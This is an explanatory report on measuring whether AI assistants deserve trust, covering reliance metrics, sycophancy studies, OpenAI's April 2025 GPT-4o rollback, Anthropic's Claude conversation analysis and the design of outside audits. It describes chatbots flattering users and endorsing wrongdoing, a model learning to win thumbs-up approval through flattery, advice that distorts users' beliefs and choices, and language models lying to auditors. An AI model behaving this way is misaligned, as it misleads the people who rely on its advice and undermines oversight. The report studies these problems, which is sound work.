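A single trust score is especially hard to interpret for a chatbot that does many things. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks, but participants carried their expectations from one task to the next. If they finished a task believing the AI was 10 points more accurate, they expected it to be 3 to 4 points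 more accurate at the next. They also revised their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted. Someone who has seen a chatbot correct grammar well may therefore expect too much of it on a tax question.

### Watching what people do with advice

Researchers who measure behaviour usually have people answer a question alone, show them the AI's advice, and let them change their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The most informative cases are those in which either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both. Two ratios summarise them:

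relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right one ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a caseworker decides benefit claims with the help of an AI. In 40 claims, her first decision is wrong and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's decision in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 30/40 = 0.75. In another 20 claims, her first decision is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her decision in 8 of them and switches to the AI's in the other 12, so her relative self-reliance is 8/20 = 0.40. Those 12 switches are over-reliance on the AI, whether she rates her trust in it at 2 or 6 out of 7.

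The example also shows that people can over-rely on AI advice even when it improves their decisions overall. Across the 60 claims, the caseworker would have made 20 correct decisions alone, makes 38 with the AI, and would have made 40 by accepting every recommendation. The advice nearly doubles her number of correct decisions, but 12 claimants get a wrong decision they would not have received without it.

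Many studies use cruder measures. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched. The caseworker's total of 42 switches, like a log of acceptances, would not reveal her 12 mistakes. Benk and Sokol add that researchers define trust and reliance differently but measure both in much the same way, by counting how often users follow the AI. Researchers who do this can't discover that people rely on a system they distrust.

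The reliance ratios also have limits. Twenty of the 22 studies used laypeople, often on unfamiliar tasks, and seven only simulated an AI. The ratios require a right answer, and many requests to chatbots don't have one. The procedure may also change the behaviour it measures, because participants must answer before they see the AI's advice, and Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Most people ask a chatbot a question because they don't have an answer yet, so they may accept bad advice more readily in daily life than in these experiments.

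### Is well-calibrated trust the right aim?

Users' trust is calibrated when their belief in a system matches how well it works. Most research treats calibration as the goal, but Benk and Sokol argue that this goal suits only decisions with known options and a checkable answer. They imagine a hiker at a fork in thick fog, with a storm coming, who follows an AI's advice to take the shorter path. The path is shorter, but it has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the AI about the distance, but nothing in the advice led them to consider whether to wait, turn back or ask someone with more experience.

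Calibration also assumes that the user's goals stay the same. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job may want different things by the end of the conversation, partly because of what the chatbot wrote. Her later satisfaction would then be a poor test of the advice.

Benk and Sokol propose judging how well people reached a decision instead of how it turned out, but they acknowledge that this has difficulties. Most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful. Other researchers think a stricter mathematical definition of reliance would be enough. Benk and Sokol reply that such definitions still assume that the options and their values are known. Their argument leaves calibration useful for questions that have a right answer, such as whether a resident qualifies for a benefit, so people who use a city's benefits chatbot need their trust to match its accuracy.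 Calibration is harder to apply to advice about a quarrel with a friend, which may have no right answer.

### Flattery, trust and the willingness to apologise

In a study of advice about personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models also endorsed the user's actions much more often than human advisers, who did so in 39% of cases. The widely quoted result that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than people did appears to be a difference in percentage points, because a relative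 increase can't be calculated from the human rate of zero on the Reddit posts.

A third test used 6,560 statements about problematic actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Among replies that clearly took a side, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time. A typical model gave about 1,430 such replies, so clear endorsements made up roughly a tenth of its total. The researchers report that models still endorsed actions much more often than people did when replies were counted in other ways.

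They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States and registered their plans in advance. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply, although an AI wrote every reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

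| Effect of the sycophantic AI, in points on scales running up to 7 | Warm or machine-like reply (804 people) | Reply from "AI" or "human" (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its performance | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
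| Trust in its morality | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, participants who got the sycophantic AI were about 10% less willing to apologise, make things better or change their behaviour, and about 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In messages to the other person in the conflict, half of the participants who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

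Participants were randomly assigned to an AI, so the difference in advice caused both the higher trust and the lower willingness to make amends. A company that compared the two versions only on quality, trust and intention to return would have chosen the sycophantic one. Participants did not seem to notice the sycophancy. They described both kinds of AI as objective equally often, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*.

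The second experiment also found a difference between trust and influence. Participants who thought a person had written the reply scored about one point higher on trust in its morality than those who thought an AI had. Yet the sycophantic reply affected both groups' views of the conflict about equally. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result from a study of 2,800 people, some of whom saw a warning above the chat that the AI was sycophantic. A drop in trust scores therefore doesn't prove that users are better protected.

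### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The experiments compared an agreeing adviser with a disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't include a neutral adviser because participants often read "neutral" replies as mild approval. Without one, the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery raising trust and how much from criticism lowering it.

In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. The AI could tell a participant who had done nothing wrong that her behaviour was unjustified, and an apology from her would not be an improvement. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger in the imagined conflicts, where at least the Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. All three experiments also measured people's intentions shortly after the advice, not whether they later apologised.

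The published criticism concerns the comparison with people. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University wrote in a July 2026 letter to *Science* that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people behave in real relationships, where they flatter one another too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng also warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and lose users. Cheng and colleagues answered that they had deliberately compared the models with outsiders with no stake in the conflict, since many users expect an AI to be neutral. The models were also more approving than paid online workers. Friends might well be as sycophantic as a chatbot, but this would only affect the claim that AI flatters more than people do, because the experiments compared one AI with another.

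Trust scales also measure only users' attitudes toward the AI, so they miss any effect on how users feel about other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) examines this in five studies, one of them longitudinal, with 3,075 participants.

### When flattery lowers trust

Other experiments show that more flattery doesn't always increase trust in a chatbot. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either kept a balanced view or moved toward the user's opinion, and that either paid compliments or stayed neutral in tone. Moving toward the user's opinion raised trust when the tone was neutral, but made the chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust when it also paid compliments. Cheng and colleagues found tentative evidence of a similar pattern, with sycophancy raising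 trust in the AI's morality less when the reply was also warm and chatty. Users can apparently recognise effusive flattery, but agreement without it is harder to detect and probably more dangerous.

*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) suggests something similar. Participants read AI replies to personal and workplace conflicts. The replies ranged across five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic, and participants noticed a sharp change between the supportive and sycophantic ones. Moderate validation may have increased trust because the AI still seemed capable of useful analysis.

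*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. Three were instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and the default version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the default version with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%. Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Their average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.26 for the default version.

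Making the assistant more independent lowered users' approval, but the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the default on trust, respect or satisfaction. One likely reason is that the default was already agreeable. On three tests with two possible answers, it matched the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of cases, whereas an assistant that ignored the user's view would match it about half the time.

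This does not show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and participants never saw how the versions did on the accuracy test. The objective version may also have lost points because of its tone, which the researchers did not vary separately. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the versions, and there was no detectable difference in the quality of their final drafts. Accuracy under pressure may matter far more for a question about medication than for a complaint about the wrong headphones.

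### What national surveys can and cannot tell

National surveys measure whether a sample of the public trusts AI. They can show how attitudes vary with age or education, whether those attitudes are changing, and what expectations people are likely to bring to a new product. These expectations matter, since in the skin-cancer study people's general inclination to trust AI predicted their trust in a particular system.

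Surveys of this kind reveal little about any one product. A respondent who says she distrusts AI may be thinking of driverless cars, hiring software or a chatbot she has never used. If 2% of adults use a product, a survey of 1,000 adults will include about 20 users, so an estimate of the share who trust it would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Interviewing more users would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether the product deserved their trust.

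People's survey answers may also differ from how they react to a real assistant. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people most often named truthfulness as a value they wanted from AI, yet participants in their own study gave the version built for accuracy the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. A national trust figure would also barely change if one city corrected its benefits chatbot.

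## Do approval ratings and live tests show whether a product benefits its users?

A company that runs a chatbot can learn much more about its own product than it could from a national survey, because it can give some users a different version and compare how the two groups respond. Such tests are a good way to measure which version people like and use more. They can also show whether people end up better off, but only if the company measures that too. In 2025 OpenAI relied partly on such a test when it released a version of ChatGPT that it withdrew within days.

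### How an A/B test works

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and others another version, and compares the two groups. Suppose 10,000 people get the current chatbot and 10,000 get a new one, and 60% of the first group and 62% of the second come back the next day. If people were equally likely to return to either version, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. Random assignment also makes the groups alike in other respects, so the new version is almost certainly the reason more people returned.

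OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of users after the model passes the company's safety checks. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

Ratings, choices between two answers, and usage data are all quick to collect, but people usually rate or choose before they have acted on the advice. Usage data is also ambiguous. Someone who comes back four times because the first three answers failed counts as more active than someone who got a good answer straight away.

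OpenAI defends counting return visits by arguing that people come back to things they find useful. This is reasonable for computer code, which a programmer can run to see whether it works, but less convincing for advice about a marriage, which may feel helpful for months before the user finds out it was bad.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 OpenAI's engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI then tested these updates on some of its users, and that a version called HH did best. People preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

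The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss this sycophancy. OpenAI's vaguer account is that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing. OpenAI's pre-release checks also included no sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

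OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions. It began releasing HH to all users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. When one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about a day. On 2 May OpenAI published a longer explanation and described the release as "the wrong call".

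The update added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also counted this kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval through flattery was likely to do well on it. A larger test would only have measured that approval more precisely.

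The rollback did not fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The company did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

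OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to improve its A/B tests. It also said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release despite good metrics, add a test phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

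OpenAI published results on the first two promises within months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for its next major model, gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of GPT-5, where lower is better. OpenAI had also started using live A/B tests to measure sycophancy as well as approval. In early tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

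These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the flattery that the score detects while still flattering people in other ways. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that sycophancy may become harder for users to notice and therefore more dangerous.

OpenAI later extended its testing to emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes an update of 3 October 2025 that was prepared with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%. By then, users could also choose between several personalities, as OpenAI had promised after the rollback.

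The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to check from outside, because it concerns how OpenAI weighs different rewards in training. OpenAI still faced commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

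### What 1.5 million Claude conversations showed

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared approval with signs of possible harm on a much larger scale. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for those that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

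Suppose a woman asks Claude about a difficult relationship. If Claude confirms without question that her partner is manipulative, it may distort her view of reality. If it tells her to put self-protection ahead of communication, it may replace her values with its own. If it writes an angry message that she sends unchanged, she may do something she would not otherwise have done.

The researchers could not see what users believed or did afterwards, so they mainly measured the potential for each distortion. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in every relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. The table combines Anthropic's summary of these ratings with user approval from a separate sample.

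| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Approval of moderate and severe cases | Approval when users seem to have acted on or adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

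Severe potential to distort beliefs was rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software. A product's average approval rating could therefore come mostly from coding conversations and be a poor measure of the conversations where advice is most likely to do harm.

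The approval figures come from more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users rated potentially distorting conversations above average, but their ratings were below average where they seemed to have acted on the advice or adopted Claude's value judgments. Some of these users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

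This reversal suggests that people may like advice until they see its consequences, but it is partly due to how the researchers identified these cases. They looked for expressions of regret, and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs up. For distorted beliefs, they looked for signs that the user had been convinced, such as "you've opened my eyes", which naturally go with high ratings. The result still shows that a person can be misled and satisfied at the same time, but not how most users would rate the same advice a month later.

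The ratings have other weaknesses. They come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how those people would have rated a less distorting answer to the same question. The proportion of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, but this may be because different people started giving ratings or because users became more willing to discuss personal problems.

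The rates in the table are also less precise than they look. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but high overall agreement is weak evidence of accuracy on rare cases, as with GPT-4o's judgments of stereotypes. If Claude wrongly gave the severe rating for distorted beliefs to one conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the reported cases. The rates could also be too low, because the first filter missed roughly one in ten of the conversations it should have kept.

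High approval would do more damage if developers trained models to maximise it directly. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to reward a chatbot in training. It scored answers to 360 invented prompts designed to elicit distorting behaviour from a chatbot. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not clearly increase or reduce such behaviour. Anthropic's preference model was thus safer than raw thumbs-up ratings would have been, but it did not reliably steer Claude away from distorting behaviour.

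### How Clio summarises chats that staff do not read

The researchers used methods from Anthropic's Clio tool. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers, and puts similar answers in the same group.
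3. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or comes from too few accounts.
4. Another model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A further check removes descriptions that still contain private information, and Clio arranges the rest under broader headings.

If 400 people ask whether their partner is lying to them, an analyst using Clio might see a group called "advice about dishonesty in relationships" and its size, but not the conversations themselves. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. When the researchers tested it on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, it assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result does not validate the disempowerment ratings, because recognising a topic is easier than deciding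 whether advice distorted someone's values.

The promise that staff do not read conversations applies to research like this. When Anthropic instead uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and it can trace results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read flagged conversations. Even for research use, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes that Clio's safeguards are strong enough to protect private information.

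Clio's privacy protections also hide some harms from evaluators, because a harm that affects only one or two people will not form a large enough group to appear. The disempowerment study looked at each conversation separately, so it could not connect a user's request for advice in March with her regret in April.

In a spring 2026 pilot, Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, run their own studies on about 250,000 conversations each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could not block findings for being inconvenient. But the teams could not read the conversations to check their results, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes mistakes hard to catch. The teams first tried out their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations.

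### Trials that measure benefit

The most direct way to find out whether a product helps people is to give it to a random half of a group and compare how the two halves are doing weeks later. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) did this with a well-being AI at several universities. People with the AI reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.33 after six. A gap of 0.33 means the average person with the AI scored higher than about 63% of the control group. This is a modest but real benefit if people reported their feelings accurately.

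In the same trial, loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, probably because students were making friends, though it fell faster among those with the AI. Without a control group, the AI would have appeared responsible for the whole improvement.

A companion chatbot did less well in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which had people spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Both groups kept to the routine about 6.6 days a week, so low use doesn't explain the result. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with other people after one and two weeks, which could be good or bad depending on whether they acted on it.

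The two trials tested different products on different people, so their results do not contradict each other. They show that regular use does not guarantee benefit. Sharma and colleagues also cite two randomised trials of longer-term AI use that found no lasting improvement in well-being. In one, by Luettgau and colleagues, people readily followed the AI's personal advice but were no better off for it.

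A trial also needs a comparison that suits its question. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations with one group, to another group's survey answers, and to no personal information about the third. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed over the five days mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Without the third group, the researchers might have attributed those changes to personalisation. But everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

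Companies could answer similar questions by withholding a new feature from a small share of users, perhaps 1%, for several months. This would be fairly easy for a feature such as memory but harder for a whole assistant, because people refused one chatbot could use another.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) illustrates the value of asking users again later. Immediately after a single session, 61.7% of people who had talked to a chatbot reported a sudden insight, compared with 19.3% of those who had only completed a survey. Among people who replied seven days later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8%, so most of the difference had lasted. However, an insight may feel important without helping anyone recover. The study also reports a sustained reduction in distress, which is closer to what a user would want from such a chatbot.

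A follow-up has to include people who have stopped using the product. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot, and 100 of them act on bad advice and never return. If the company surveys its current users a month later, it will miss all 100.

Studies without random assignment are easier to run but harder to interpret. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) links using chatbots for companionship to lower well-being, especially among people who use them intensively. The chatbots may have made those people unhappy, or unhappy people may have turned to chatbots. A month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT had a similar problem. Participants who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but participants partly chose how much to use it, so the study could not show that heavy use caused those outcomes.

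Small trials cannot detect rare harms. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That figure does not show how many would have had these signs without ChatGPT. A trial would need roughly 34,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that a chatbot doubled a risk of 0.07%. A company could easily reach that number in an A/B test, so the best design for rare harms may be a live test with follow-up questions about users' health.

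Comparing a chatbot with no help at all also doesn't show whether a person would have helped more. Researchers could add a group that talks to a friend or a trained adviser, and a city could compare its benefits chatbot with its telephone helpline. Cheng and colleagues used human judgments as a comparison to show how readily chatbots took the user's side, but a study of benefit would have to compare what happened to people after they got the advice.

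Driverless cars are much easier to assess than products that give personal advice. An injury is a clear outcome that somebody usually records, while nobody keeps a comparable record of marriages damaged by bad advice. If driverless cars were involved in 20 injury crashes over 40 million miles, their rate would be 0.5 per million miles. An evaluator could compare this with the rate for human drivers on the same kinds of road, and passengers' ratings would not affect the result.

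### When does an experiment breach users' trust?

Most users would probably not object to an ordinary A/B test if the company had good reason to think both versions were safe. The alternative is often to give an untested version to everyone, which exposes more people to the risk and leaves no comparison group. Asking users for permission to change a menu or a font every time would also annoy them without protecting anyone.

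The GPT-4o update was more serious. OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It later promised an opt-in test phase, which suggests that people in the A/B test had not volunteered. Some users were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Someone who asked that week whether to leave her husband could not have known that the chatbot had just become more likely to agree with her.

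The A/B test is easier to defend than the full release, because it involved a small number of users and a model that had passed OpenAI's safety checks. By the time of the full release, OpenAI knew that some of its own testers had doubts, and it still gave the new version to hundreds of millions of people without warning them. If a breach of trust means acting against interests that users reasonably expected a company to protect, there is a strong case that the release was one, even though OpenAI meant to improve the product and quickly reversed the change.

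The Google DeepMind trial involved similarly personal conversations, but its participants had signed up for a study and were paid, and an internal ethics board had approved it. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the chatbot escalating the emotional tone of conversations, and they changed its instructions before the main trial. Afterwards they told all participants, including those who had dropped out, which version of the chatbot they had used and why, and offered to delete their data.

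A company can test a new layout without all of this, but it needs nearly all of it when an experiment might affect users' mental health or relationships, or when it suspects that one version is worse. For example, measuring the effects of flattery directly requires flattering some people. Researchers can do this with volunteers, but a company that did it secretly to its customers would be betraying them, however useful the results. Withholding a feature from a group of users raises the same issue if the feature improves safety.

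People who volunteer to try new versions are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most users and may react differently to flattery, so OpenAI was sensible to plan its opt-in phase as an addition to its other tests. Volunteers could try a version first, when the risks are least understood, and a random sample of ordinary users could follow once the worst problems had been fixed.

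## What can an outside auditor establish, and can the result be manipulated?

Some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update, but the public learned this only after the update. An outside auditor can check a system without relying on the company's account, but what the auditor can establish depends on how much it can see and whether the company behaves the same way when it knows it is being audited.

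### What each kind of access can show

| Method, from least access to most | Can show | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries from outside | Whether the system treats chosen inputs differently | What real users ask, or what happens after the output |
| Paired fake applicants | Whether a name changes the employer's response | Which stage or person caused the difference |
| Data donated by users | What real people received | What everybody else received |
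| Records supplied by the company | Outcomes for everyone on file, often stage by stage | Anything the company did not record or hand over |
| Full inside access | How the system works and what its developers tested | How people fare in use, unless the auditor also gets those records |

Auditors need only black-box access to use test queries and fake applicants, meaning they send inputs and read outputs without seeing the model or its data. Vadlamani and colleagues write that outside researchers, charities and users typically work this way. Trusted audit firms may also get documents and controlled tests, and regulators may get system logs. Only a company's own teams normally see everything.

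More access does not help an auditor answer every question. Wilson and colleagues read pymetrics's source code but did not find the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues later found in the company's records. Submitting fake applicants would not have helped either, because changing the name on a set of game results would probably not have changed the outcome.

Auditors who rely on company records also face problems. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) mentions companies that repeatedly delayed promised data and shared data with errors that undermined published research. During a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, the algorithm being examined changed without notice.

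### How many people does an audit need?

An auditor who compares two groups needs enough people in each to tell a real gap from chance. Suppose about half of each group gets the favourable outcome, and the auditor samples n people from each. At the usual 95% level, the margin of error for the gap is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.5 × 0.5/n)

For a margin of 0.05, n is about 770 people per group. An auditor who then measured a gap of 8 percentage points could be fairly confident that the true gap was between 3 and 13 points. Halving the margin requires four times as many people, or about 3,070 per group.

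Finding these people can be harder than testing them. If the smaller group makes up 4% of users, a random sample needs about 19,000 people to include 770 of its members. An auditor who used the whole sample would need only about 10,000, because the 9,600 people in the larger group would be enough to estimate that group's rate almost exactly. A data-donation project with 1,000 volunteers would include only about 40 people from the smaller group, and its margin of error would be 16 points. An auditor who wants a separate result for each of 20 kinds of job needs 20 such samples.

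An auditor who invents the applications can give half of them names from one group and half names from the other. Sending each application twice, once with a name from each group, makes the estimate more precise because differences between applications no longer add noise. If the name changes the result in 10% of pairs, about 150 pairs are enough for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

### Seven stages at a Barcelona job agency

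Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with the help of TalentClue, a search platform made by another company. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the whole process using about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
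2. The agency assigns it to one of its analysts.
3. The analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and search words.
4. TalentClue searches the database of candidates.
5. The analyst receives a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews people and decides.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only these figures would have missed a difference in the shortlists and reported that the agency treated men and women equally.

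| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time work and worse for other jobs. In 15 of 20 sectors, the vacancies matched to women also paid less on average than those matched to men. Spanish candidates reached the shortlist 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% for candidates from other EU countries. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Older people may not have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

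The audit could not establish what caused these gaps, largely because the agency kept no record of its analysts' searches. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody knows how often they did so. Spanish job titles also often have a masculine and a feminine form, so an analyst who searched for only one might have missed people who used the other. The agency did not record whom a search left out, and neither the agency nor the auditor could see how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates. The auditor therefore could not tell from the data whether a gap came from a badly chosen search word or a biased ranking rule.

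Galdón-Clavell had no information on candidates' skills, qualifications or experience, so some of the gaps may reflect differences between the candidates. She argues that the gap in full-time work cannot come from candidates' preferences, because analysts do the matching. This claim seems too strong, since a profile may include the hours a person wants. The significance tests also treat each pairing as independent, although the same person can appear in many, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The reassuring hiring figure may be the weakest evidence, because the agency did not systematically collect data on what happened after the shortlist.

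If Barcelona Activa logged every search, a later auditor could rerun some of them with different words and see who appeared. This would separate part of the analysts' influence from the software's, even if TalentClue's maker kept its method secret.

### When is inside access worth fighting for?

Auditors usually want more access than companies are willing to give. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested when more access makes a difference. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each network's access to the audited model, its number of queries or examples, and its size, which stood in for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the auditor received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical score behind the answer, and higher levels added the model's hidden layers, which hold the intermediate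 steps of its calculation.

The researchers first had the auditors estimate the gap between two groups in 1,650 simple classifiers. Using more queries, up to 100 at a time, reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, as long as the auditor was large enough to use them. Making the auditor larger reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs, which an outsider can already see.

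Inside access mattered much more for catching a dishonest developer. In this test, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. The researchers measured how often an auditor rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 50%. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 50%, however many queries they had. On average, seeing the model's numerical score added 8 percentage points, the hidden layer nearest the output 6, and the one nearest the input another 5.

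In the last test, auditors had to distinguish lies from honest replies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored 90% with 3,000 examples but no access to hidden layers, and 92% with access to one hidden layer and 100 examples. With access to one hidden layer and 3,000 examples, they scored 98%. For auditors with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 99% to 67% on kinds of lie they had not trained on.

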